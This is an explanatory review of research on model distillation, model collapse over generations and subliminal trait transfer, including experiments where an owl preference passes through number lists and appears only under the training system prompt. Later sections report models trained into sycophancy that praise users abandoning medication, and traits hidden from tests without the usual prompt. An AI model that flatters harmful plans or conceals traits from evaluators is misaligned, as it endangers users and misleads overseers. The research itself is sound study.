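| Small image classifier | 39.3 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Medium image classifier | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| Large image classifier | 34.8 | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| Smaller SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

The human-fitted teacher scores 61.7% at predicting people. Its students come close to that score, and two exceed it. Students of the original teacher also predict people better than their teacher, which scores 44.2%. One likely reason is that the training examples were chosen by drawing two pictures from one cluster, which emphasises broad categories that people also use, such as animals and vehicles.

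Distillation moved DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, close to its teacher's level of agreement with people, even when DINOv2 had started out higher. On a new test with 473 participants, in which the three pictures came from very different categories, DINOv2 matched the majority's choice 57.4% of the time before distillation. The original teacher scored 50.2%, and distillation from it lowered DINOv2's score to 49.4%. Using the human-fitted teacher instead, which scored 68.0%, raised DINOv2's score to 68.6%.

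The new test also recorded people's response times. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these with each model's uncertainty, or how evenly it divided its probability among the three pairs. For the sets from very different categories, the correlation was between about 0 and 0.18 before distillation and roughly 0.4 to 0.5 after distillation from the human-fitted teacher. Distillation can therefore make a student more uncertain on the sets that take people longer. However, distilling DINOv2 from the original teacher lowered the correlation.

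The benefits were largest for broad distinctions and smaller for fine ones, such as those between two pictures from the same category. On a separate set of similarity ratings, the method clearly helped with animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect that the original human data contained too few examples of those three categories. They also warn that people's concepts vary between individuals and cultures. The teacher learned how often people disagree about a set of pictures, but not who disagrees, so it would pass on a minority's way of grouping things only as uncertainty.

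### The signal, the student's size and the measure

Model size explains little of the difference between these results. The small and large image classifiers ended up within 1.4 points of each other. Gautam and Jha suggest that their student's low scores are partly due to its limited capacity, but smaller language models have done far better on similar questions.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions about who believes what. Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone raised a half-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 30.3% to 81.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 70.8%. Imitation can therefore work, at least when the student imitates correct answers rather than a teacher's reasoning.

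However, those scores may reflect the benchmark more than the models' abilities. Some questions ask where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is. After fine-tuning, the half-billion-parameter model answered 88.2% of such questions correctly, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning answered 46.2%. Scripts generated the stories from templates, and Lu and colleagues suspect that models learn rules that fit the templates. With reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its score almost doubled. The fine-tuned models also lost nearly all their ability to do school mathematics. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a student can follow what a real person believes.

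The remaining explanation is the training signal, and the best evidence for it comes from the vision experiment. Fitting the teacher to human data added 9 to 16 points when the students and the loss stayed the same. But the researchers trained for nearly the same quality they tested. The reaction-time study tested a quality that nobody had trained for, so its students might have failed either because they learned by imitation or because nothing in their training rewarded a human-like division of effort.

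An experiment could separate these explanations by training three copies of one model on the same problems. The first would imitate R1's text, the second would use reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, and the third would imitate text chosen to be longer for problems that people take longer to answer. If the third copy matched people on new kinds of problem, imitation would be adequate and the problem would be the text the students were given to imitate. If only the second copy did, Hu and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

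## What mathematics predicts over many generations

In the experiments described so far, one teacher model passes its picture of people to one student. In a lineage, each student becomes the next teacher, so a loss too small to notice in one step can add up over many generations.

Suppose researchers ask a population who should look after an elderly parent. 70% say the family, 25% say a care home, and 5%, mostly members of one small religious community, say the congregation. A model, generation zero, has learned these shares exactly. It answers the question *N* times, generation one learns the shares from those answers, and so on. Every answer is a single word, and every model fits its training data perfectly. Real models are much messier, but in this example we can calculate separately how chance, the method of generating answers, and the addition of human data affect the 5%.

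### Losing a view by chance

Suppose each model gives 50 answers. On average, 2.5 of generation zero's answers will be "congregation", but the number varies, and there is a 7.7% chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) that none will be. Generation one would then give that answer a probability of zero. No later model could recover it, because nothing in the chain would contain it any more. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. It can eliminate a rare gene variant from a small population even if the variant does no harm.

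One can measure the diversity of views as the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. Its expected value shrinks by a fixed factor in every generation:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_n]=D_0\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n,\qquad D=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

It starts at 0.445 and with 50 answers per generation falls to about 0.364 after ten.

The expected share of the congregation view stays at 5%, because sampling is as likely to overstate the view as to understate it and the errors cancel out over many chains. But by the tenth generation the view has disappeared from roughly six chains in ten, and its share in the others averages more than 10%. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge what happens in a single chain, since a developer trains only one.

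With 50,000 answers per generation, chance hardly matters. The probability of losing the view in one step is almost zero, diversity after ten generations is still 0.445 to three decimal places, and the congregation's share typically moves by about 0.3 percentage points. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves more generally that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. In the example, the view has an even chance of disappearing within about six generations if each model gives 50 answers, and within about 7,000 if each gives 50,000.

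So the total size of a training set is a poor guide to the risk. A set with trillions of words may contain only a few dozen passages on how a small community cares for its old people.

### What counts as collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term "model collapse" for such losses in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In an earlier version of the paper, they distinguished early collapse, in which a model starts to lose rare content, from late collapse, in which it mixes up distinct kinds of content and produces a distribution that hardly resembles the original. They traced the damage to three kinds of error, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists as statistical approximation (the sample is finite), functional expressivity (the model may be unable to represent the true distribution)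 and functional approximation (training may not find the best fit). The three-view example has only statistical approximation error.

Other researchers define collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern the average error on real data, others the loss of variety or of rare content, and others the value of additional data. Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators on their own output and saw the error double by the fifth generation and then level off, which they called collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) defined collapse as an error that grows without limit, so they concluded from the same figure that the models had avoided it.

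Even within one paper, the definitions can refer to different effects. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the average error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the curve does narrow and lose its tails, but that the error grows without limit because the curve's centre moves away from the true one.

For a picture of people, the most important definition of collapse is the loss of rare content, which can happen long before anything that looks like general failure. Schaeffer and colleagues play down total collapse, when only one answer is left. They say the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to *N* times the entropy of the original distribution, and conclude that developers could train trillions of models on today's volume of public text before noticing its onset.

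The formula holds for two possible answers but not for many. Each answer in a chain copies one from the previous generation, and after about 2*N* generations on average, all *N* current answers descend from a single original answer. The expected time to total collapse can't be longer than that, however high the entropy. The conclusion about total collapse still holds, because twice a quadrillion is still an enormous number. But the congregation view can disappear well before total collapse. With 50 answers per generation, total collapse takes about 63 generations on average, and this 5% view has usually gone within ten.

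### Losing a view by sharpening

Chance can push a share either way. Common methods of generating text push it in one direction, because developers often make a model favour its more likely words to get more coherent text. The usual way is to lower the temperature *τ*, which changes each probability as follows:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the shares of each answer stay the same from one generation to the next. At 0.8, generation zero's answers are 76.2% family, 21.0% care home and 2.8% congregation. Generation one learns these shares, and sampling its answers at 0.8 sharpens them again. By the fifth generation the shares are 95.8%, 4.1% and 0.03%, and by the tenth "family" makes up 99.99% of the answers.

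Collecting more answers does not help, because even with a million answers per generation the students would only learn the sharpened shares more precisely. Over ten generations, a temperature slightly below 1 damages the minority view far more than a sample of only 50 answers does on average.

Nucleus sampling, another common setting, excludes less likely words entirely. The model chooses only from the most likely words that together reach some total probability, often 95%. After sharpening at 0.8, "family" and "care home" together have 97.2%, so "congregation" would disappear in the first generation. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses 0.8 and 95% as the default settings in an experiment that trained models on their own text for ten generations and measured the loss of linguistic variety.

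The calculation probably overstates the speed in practice. Temperature acts on each token, and a model may express the same view in many ways, so the effect on a view's share depends on where in the sentence the alternatives diverge. More importantly, a real model doesn't fit its training data exactly. Guo and colleagues restarted every generation from the same base model, which already contained some information about what people think, and three passes over the new text would not erase all of it. Still, the direction of the effect matches what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in chains of small language models. When each model was trained only on its predecessor's text, the error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

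### Keeping old data

In those chains, each model's output replaced all earlier training data, a setup researchers call replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared it with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data and all earlier models' outputs. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error on stories like the originals rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed the same or fell with accumulation.

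They explain the difference with a calculation for linear regression. There is a true straight-line relationship between *d* input variables and an output, and each output includes random noise of variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. The first model fits *N* real data points. It then produces *N* new outputs, with fresh noise, for the next model to fit. The expected error of the *n*-th model is

$$E_{replace}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{accumulate}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

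When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, each model adds its full noise to the noise it inherited. When the data accumulates instead, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*<sup>2</sup> as much squared error. The tenth model's squared error is therefore 10 times the first model's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it stays below 1.65 times the first model's over any number of generations.

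The same sum applies to chance losses in the three-view example. Suppose the developer keeps 50 human answers with the right shares and adds 50 model answers every generation, at a temperature of 1. Expected diversity after ten generations is 0.440, compared with 0.364 under replacement.

Having more data is not enough by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case in which the training set grows just as fast but each model's text replaces all earlier data. The error then grows slowly but without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. In the three-view example, each generation loses a fraction 1/*N* of the expected diversity, so some diversity lasts forever only if *N* grows fast enough for these fractions to have a finite sum. If the number of answers starts at 50 and doubles every generation, the chain never loses more than about 4% of its expected diversity.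 Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for regression and bell curves, collapse without such growth is certain, and not only true on average, unless the chain keeps its old data. Chazelle and Wang (2016) similarly found in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, a mathematical study of languages passed from teacher to learner, that slightly and steadily lengthening the training sessions is enough to keep a language going.

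The error bound has several assumptions: inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, at least *d* + 2 data points, batches of equal size, and the same inputs in every generation. The important one for a picture of people is that each model's outputs are right on average apart from what it inherited. Sharpening violates it. If every model answers at a temperature of 0.8, keeping all the old data slows the loss of the congregation view but does not stop it. Its share in each generation, in per cent, would be:

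| Generation | Previous model's answers only | All earlier data kept | Half fresh human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

In the middle column the share would keep falling towards zero, because the original human answers become an ever smaller part of the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in models that generate pictures of faces, where the error rose slowly over the generations even with accumulation. The faces still differed in major ways such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

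Their language models showed no such rise, even at a temperature of 0.3. That is reassuring about average error, but average error is a poor measure of whether rare content survives. The stories are also a weak test of what happens to a picture of people, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" data at a kindergarten reading level.

### Adding fresh human answers

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of new human data. If half of every training set consists of new human answers and 5% of those are "congregation", that answer's share of the training set can't fall below 2.5%. With sharpening at 0.8, the share settles at about 3.3%, because the new human data offset the loss from sharpening in each generation.

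The picture is still distorted, with "family" at 76% instead of 70%. If only a tenth of the data were human, the guaranteed floor for "congregation" would be 0.5%. The floor also depends on the human data being large and representative. With 25 human answers per generation, there is a 28% chance that none of them is "congregation". But a later human sample can bring the view back, which can't happen in a chain without human data.

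Researchers disagree about how much human data a chain needs. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites one analysis in which a chain is stable only if the ratio of synthetic to real data stays below a threshold, and another in which even a very small synthetic share does harm unless it shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement again comes from different definitions of collapse. A picture that settles at 3.3% has not collapsed by one definition, because it is stable, but it has collapsed by another, because it is worse than the 5% that human data alone would have given.

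### Is replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation study, consider replacement highly unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model, developers already hold large stores of human text, and the quality of training data has been rising. They expect that models trained on a mixture of old and new data won't have a catastrophic increase in average error. They also expect some rare content to disappear, with much of the harm falling on small groups, but say it is unclear how much will disappear and how quickly.

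This seems right for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training and the one they set out to assess. Distillation can look much more like replacement. At that stage, a student may train only on its teacher's text, and if it later becomes a teacher, its own student may train only on the text it generates. But each student usually starts from a base model trained on a great deal of human text, which makes the resemblance weaker.

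The outcome also depends on which models learn from which. If ten students all learn from generation zero, each is one step from the human data and none inherits another's losses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves more generally that, in a wide range of settings, a model in a network can learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing if its sources are stable. It collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that is cut off from stable sources.

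Models that learn from one another can also become more alike without losing any view. Suppose that 5% of people in one country say "congregation" and 35% in another, and that each country has its own model. If each model learns half from its own country's people and half from the other model, the shares settle at 15% and 25%. Both models still express the view, but the difference between them is 10 points instead of 30. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) derives this smoothing for networks of any shape. It doesn't prove that an equilibrium always exists, but it shows that a network near one returns to it if the synthetic share is small enough. The share must be smaller when models react strongly to one another.

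Wang, Pang and colleagues found a similar convergence in real language models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral repeatedly read posts from a shared pool, answered a question about the future of Bitcoin, and added their answers to the pool. Over 60 rounds, a measure of the distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment shows the effect of reading shared text and only suggests what training on it might do.

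### Drifting towards what the model already expects

So far the students have had no expectations of their own. Psychologists have studied learners who do, using chains in which each person learns something from the previous person and passes it on, a process called iterated learning. According to Chazelle and Wang, Frederic Bartlett was already using such chains in 1932 to expose hidden biases in people.

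In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved what happens if all the learners are Bayesian and share the same prior, meaning the probabilities *P(h)* that they give to each hypothesis *h* before seeing any data. Each learner sees data *d* from its predecessor, draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, and generates data for the next learner from that hypothesis:

$$h_n\sim P(h\mid d_{n-1}),\qquad d_n\sim P(d\mid h_n)$$

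If a learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the data it produces have the distribution that the next learner expects before seeing them. Updating on such data gives back the prior on average, so a chain that reaches the prior stays there. Under mild conditions every chain eventually reaches it, so what the first learner knew has no influence in the long run.

In the three-view example, a hypothesis is a set of shares. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a model by Florencia Reali and Griffiths in which the prior works like a number of imaginary answers that the learner adds to the real ones. Suppose every student's base model expects 1% of people to say "congregation", and holds this expectation with the strength of *A* = 10 imaginary answers. The expected share after *n* generations is then

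$$1\%+(5\%-1\%)\left(\frac{N}{N+A}\right)^n$$

With 50 real answers per generation, the view's share falls to 4.3% after one generation and 1.6% after ten. With 50,000, it barely changes in ten generations but would still eventually reach 1%. How far a lineage drifts in practice therefore depends on how strong the student's prior is relative to its data. This loss is reversible, unlike a purely random one, because a student whose prior includes the view can reintroduce it after a sample has missed it.

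Convergence to the prior may make a model's picture of people more or less accurate. If the base model had accurate expectations, a long chain would correct a teacher's mistakes. But if the base model exaggerates how far politics determines attitudes to gender roles, as the simulated survey respondents did, a lineage that starts with an accurate picture would drift towards the exaggeration. By the same logic, a trait that a developer instils only in generation zero should fade if every later student starts from an unaltered base.

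It is less clear whether the theorem applies to language models. According to Guo and colleagues, Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that it does if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference, and that repeated self-training then amplifies a model's biases step by step. Unlike learning from a prompt, training changes the model's weights, so Guo and colleagues claim only a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. They cite evidence that learners trained by gradient descent behave in broadly the same way. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners and that ignoring the difference can turn iterated learning into model collapse.

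The proof also requires each learner to draw its hypothesis at random. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines models that decide deterministically instead, in which case the chain may not reveal the prior. If a student always passed on only the most probable answer, just "family" would remain after one step, even if the student predicted that a minority would disagree. The theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior. That assumption is reasonable when every generation restarts from one base model, but not when each model continues from its predecessor's weights or developers change base models between generations.

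A chain that settles on its learners' expectations need not be degenerate. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows mathematically that when very simple networks are trained on data generated by earlier ones, they can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. Some regular structure may therefore survive indefinitely, but it may not describe people correctly.

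### When people choose which outputs survive

Developers filter the text they train on, and users decide which outputs to share. These choices can remove a view even when sampling is perfect and the temperature is 1. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as repeated selection by two parties. The model's owner chooses which outputs the next model learns from. The public then chooses which of the next model's outputs to keep in circulation, for example by sharing them, and these join the data for later rounds.

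Both parties choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard model of preferences. The party looks at a pool of *K* outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is its rating of that output. One round of selection multiplies an output's share by

$$H(x)=K\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(Y_1)+\dots+w(Y_{K-1})}\right],\qquad w(x)=e^{r(x)}$$

where the *Y<sub>j</sub>* are the other outputs in the pool. This factor is above 1 for outputs that do better than average and below 1 for the rest. Suppose that the owner and the public both rate "family" one point above the other two answers, and that they choose between two outputs at a time. "Family" then wins 73% of direct comparisons, which is a fairly mild preference. If the next model learns from what passes both selections, a single generation raises "family" from 70% to 87% and lowers "congregation"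 from 5% to 2.1%.

Falahati and colleagues derive three long-run outcomes, depending on how far the two parties' favourite outputs coincide:

- If they have the same favourites, only those survive, in their original proportions. If both like "family" and "care home" equally and "congregation" less, the shares become 74%, 26% and zero.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. Suppose the owner likes "family" and "care home" best and the public likes "care home" and "congregation" best. Everyone in the model's picture then says "care home", although only a quarter of real people do.
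- If they have no favourites in common, the owner decides which outputs can survive and the public's preferences select among them. If the owner likes "family" and "care home" equally, and the public likes "congregation" best but prefers "care home" to "family", the result is again "care home".

The result is less secure when the owner and the public have no common favourites than in the other two cases. If each model learned only from what the public kept, a strong public preference could outweigh a weak preference of the owner's. Suppose the owner rates "congregation" one point below the other answers and the public rates it ten points above them. If both choose between two outputs at a time, the owner would roughly halve the share of "congregation" in each generation, and the public would then nearly double it. Its share would rise from 5% to 5.5% in the first generation, and it would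 eventually displace the other answers. So the owner's advantage must depend on how the public's choices enter the training data, as well as on who chooses first.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two parties' favourites differ, no such process can do three desirable things at once: keep the outputs that only one party favours, give both parties equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting distribution. The theorem covers only selection by the Bradley–Terry rule with fixed preferences. It also assumes that each model reproduces its selected data perfectly and that the original data shrink to a negligible share.

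Their experiments show the predicted patterns, but on tasks that have little to do with how a model pictures people. One experiment uses points in a plane. In the other, GPT-2 generates text and the two parties care only about how many words it contains. When both wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When they wanted different lengths, the average settled around four. This second result is hard to interpret because the paper gives two different versions of the lengths each party wanted.

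This process doesn't select for accuracy. "Congregation" disappears because people rate other answers more highly, even though it correctly describes what 5% of the population think. Real users might well prefer a familiar account of a minority to a true one, and the model would then lose the true one however accurately each student copied its teacher. Fresh human answers would prevent this only if nobody filtered them by popularity. If they also made up half of each training set, the 2.5% floor would hold here too.

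## Whether an instilled trait lasts through ten generations

If every student in a lineage starts from the same unaltered base model, a trait that a developer trains only into generation zero should fade, because each student's prior pulls it back towards the base. The theory doesn't predict how fast this happens in real language models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the speed over ten generations for a preference for owls, which they passed from model to model through lists of numbers.

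### Ten generations of number lists

Vo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, called generation zero, on 90 short exchanges in which every answer was about owls. The questions ranged from "What is your favorite animal?" to "Tell me something interesting". They then gave generation zero 30,000 short sequences of random numbers to continue, and discarded any output that contained anything except digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. They trained generation one, a fresh copy of the original Qwen model, on the remaining lists. Each later generation, up to the tenth, was another fresh copy trained on number sequences that the previous generation had continued, so only generation zero was trained on text about owls.

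They ran three such lineages with different random seeds. They asked each model 20 new questions that call for a choice of animal, such as which species a podcast episode should cover, and collected three answers to each. An answer counted if it contained the word "owl" or a close variant. Mentioning an owl is not quite the same as preferring one, but a human annotator who did not know the results agreed with the count on all 340 answers checked. The original Qwen model mentioned no owls in 300 answers.

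All three teachers named the owl every time. Generation one named it in 55.6% of answers and generation ten in 21.1%. The three lineages ended with similar counts of 12, 11 and 15 owl answers out of 60, spread over six to nine of the 20 questions in each lineage. The trait faded, but ten rounds of training only on numbers did not remove it.

More than half of the loss came in the first step, the only one in which the kind of training data changed, from text about owls to lists of numbers. After that, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate.

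### Reading the preference from the activations

Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the students. Training on owl text shifts a teacher's activations away from those of the original model, and their probe measures how much of this shift a student reproduces. For a student in the first lineage it works as follows:

1. Give 20 questions, different from the test questions, to the original model and to the teachers of the second and third lineages. Record the activations *h* at the last token of each question.
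2. For each of the two teachers *T<sub>r</sub>*, average the difference from the original model *B* over the questions *q*. Then add the two results and scale the sum to length one:

$$d_r=\operatorname{mean}_q\big[h(T_r,q)-h(B,q)\big],\qquad \hat v=\frac{d_2+d_3}{\|d_2+d_3\|}$$

3. For the student *M*, measure how far its activations on a test question have moved from the original model's in this direction:

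$$\pi(M,q)=\hat v\cdot\big[h(M,q)-h(B,q)\big]$$

A score of zero means the student has not moved in the teachers' direction. Dividing the student's score by the score of the first lineage's teacher gives the fraction of the shift that the student has kept.

The probe uses only the other two teachers, because a student might copy quirks of its lineage's own teacher that have nothing to do with owls. This substitution is adequate because all three teachers had shifted in nearly the same direction (the cosine between each teacher's shift and the direction built from the other two was 0.92–0.975, where 1 means identical). At layer 24 of 28, generation one kept about 0.75 of the teacher's score, and generation ten still kept 0.575.

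The 0.575 figure is a fraction of a distance, while 21.1% is a frequency of answers, and nobody knows how the two are related. A shift half the size could easily produce far fewer than half as many owl answers, so these figures don't establish that more of the preference survives inside the model than in its answers.

### No owls without the usual prompt

Every student learned its number lists under Qwen's default system prompt, a short instruction that comes before the user's message. Vo and colleagues repeated the test with an empty system prompt, and the owls almost vanished:

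| | Owl answers, default prompt | Owl answers, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0% |

Yet with the empty prompt, the probe's scores were positive for every generation-ten student on every question, at about 27% of the teachers' scores. When the system prompt told the students they were ChatGPT, they named the owl in 3 of 180 answers, and the probe's scores were again positive on every question.

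Without the default prompt, owl answers were already rare in generation one, so their rarity did not develop over the lineage. A single round of training on numbers seems to tie the owl preference to the prompt in use at the time. Nief and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one-step students, which mentioned wolves constantly under one system prompt and almost never under another.

Vo and colleagues then tried to put the preference into the original model, which had never had it. Using the default prompt, they measured the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the original model's, and added this direction to the original model's activations at layer 26 while it wrote. The original model then named the owl in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty prompt. The students themselves never named the owl with the empty prompt.

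Directions from two control lineages produced no owls. One control started from a plain copy of the original model. The other started from a teacher that preferred owls but so often wrote words when asked for numbers that only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter. Its students did not noticeably pick up the preference. All the directions had the same length when added, so the students in the main lineages must have learned something specific that the controls' students had not.

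### What silence shows about a trait

The generation-ten student names the owl in a fifth of its answers when it has its usual prompt, but shows no sign of owls when the prompt is empty. A developer who tested it only with an empty prompt might wrongly conclude that the trait was gone. Detecting the trait doesn't require a probe, so the easiest precaution is to repeat behavioural tests under several system prompts, including the one used in training.

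It is harder to tell whether the preference is still active inside the student when the prompt is empty, and I think the evidence that it is active is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With the empty prompt, the students scored between 26 and 31 on the probe. With the default prompt, the control student whose lineage began with only 444 lists scored 25, although its own direction produced no owls, so a score of this size is not good evidence of an owl preference. All the teachers learned from the same ten enthusiastic answers, so the direction they share may include some of the manner of those answers as well as their subject.

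The steering experiment is more specific, but it isn't conclusive either. The student directions came from activations under the default prompt, where the students' shift is more than three times as large as under the empty one. Adding these directions to the original model shows that it can express what the students learned even when the prompt is empty, but the students' own activations may contain too little of it under that prompt. The intervention was also strong, at 93% of the typical length of the activations. At half that strength, the original model named owls in only about 3% of answers with the default prompt and 6% with the empty one. Steering with a direction measured under the empty prompt would test this more directly.

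Probes also call for caution more generally, because they can read features that have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features read by a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B with the features that most affect whether the model answers "true" or "false". Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed, while removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%. Similarly, the probe in the owl study gave positive scores at all 28 layers, but adding the teachers' direction had little effect on how often the original model named owls except at layers 21 to 28.

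### Slow decay or a floor

Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate of owl answers eventually falls to near zero or levels off. If it keeps falling by a tenth each generation, it will drop below 1% at around generation 39. But Vo and colleagues found that a curve that levels off at 23% fits the pooled rates slightly better. The rate at generation ten is already below that level, so the data are evidently too noisy to show which curve is right.

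The probe's scores are smoother. From generation one onwards they follow

$$\pi_n\propto n^{-0.11}$$

and a curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three to within 0.002. On this curve, each doubling of the number of generations costs about 7% of the score. Generation 100 would still have 0.45 of the teacher's. The curve has no floor, but it falls so slowly that over any lineage a developer is likely to build, it would look as if it had one. Extrapolating from ten generations to a hundred is of course risky, and even if the score held up, nobody knows whether a student with that score would still name owls.

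### How typical the three lineages are

The lineages were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers by the same recipe with different random seeds. All eight named the owl in every answer, but the share of their outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three main lineages because most of the teacher's outputs passed, which left plenty of data for the first student. When they trained a student on only 444 lists from a teacher whose outputs mostly passed, it named the owl in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on the same teacher's full set. (Both figures come from an earlier set of test questions.) A teacher picked at random might therefore start a lineage in which the trait nearly disappears at the first step, although a developer might avoid this by asking the teacher for more numbers.

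The choice of model probably mattered too. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the one-step experiment with three models. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, the model used in the lineage study, smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. In Tang and Yen's experiment, however, Ministral did acquire some of its teacher's attitude to harm from worked science solutions. The effect was uneven even in Qwen, where students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name their teacher's favoured animal.

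All these experiments used low-rank training, which is another favourable condition, as the dispute over LoRA showed. Vo and colleagues tried two variants with more capacity in both teacher and student, and neither helped. One used an adapter of rank 64 instead of 16, and the other adapted the model's MLPs as well as its attention layers. Both teachers wrote about owls in most of their number lists, so the filter removed 85% and 94% of their output, and their first students named the owl in 1.7% and 0% of answers.

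### Seven traits in ordinary text

A teacher's outputs usually show its traits openly, unlike lists of numbers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied that case in May 2026. An operation is idempotent if doing it again changes nothing. They gave models one of seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- luck, a superstitious optimism
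- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement with whatever the user proposes
- misalignment, which they instilled with careless financial advice
- pessimism about the shares of the chip maker Nvidia
- misanthropy, a cynicism about human nature

They then trained each model's successor on that model's outputs, in one of three ways. In chat training, the successor imitated answers to requests for advice. In document training, it imitated free-form texts that its predecessor had written from a neutral opening line. The third method was preference training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each successor's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above its starting score.

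In document training, tested on three of the traits, the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials (five for bliss, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment). In the rest it mostly held steady or faded. Chat training gave similar results, and the isolated cases of growth depended on tiny differences. A luck trait that began with 24 examples grew in some runs, but with 26 examples it faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and in another set of runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. This fits the formula for learners with a prior, under which more data per generation should slow the drift back to the base.

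Growth was also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated cases of growth in chat training with new random seeds. When they kept the model that had first acquired the trait, 43 of 170 repeats showed growth, mostly those for hopelessness. When they retrained that model as well, only one of 170 did. The last figure understates how often traits grow, because the retrained model often failed to acquire the trait in the first place.

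Text quality usually fell as a trait grew stronger. One model reached nearly the maximum score for luck with answers made up almost entirely of lucky emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and misaligned ones wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural deterrent, since users and developers would soon notice such a model. Their sycophantic models are a worrying exception. Their praise became repetitive, but they remained fluent, and they applauded users who planned to stop taking their medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who monitored only coherence could easily miss the problem.

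### Restarting from the base and continuing to train

Traits grew reliably only when each cycle of preference training continued from the latest model's weights. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, which did not have the trait. In this set-up, luck and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew at all. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

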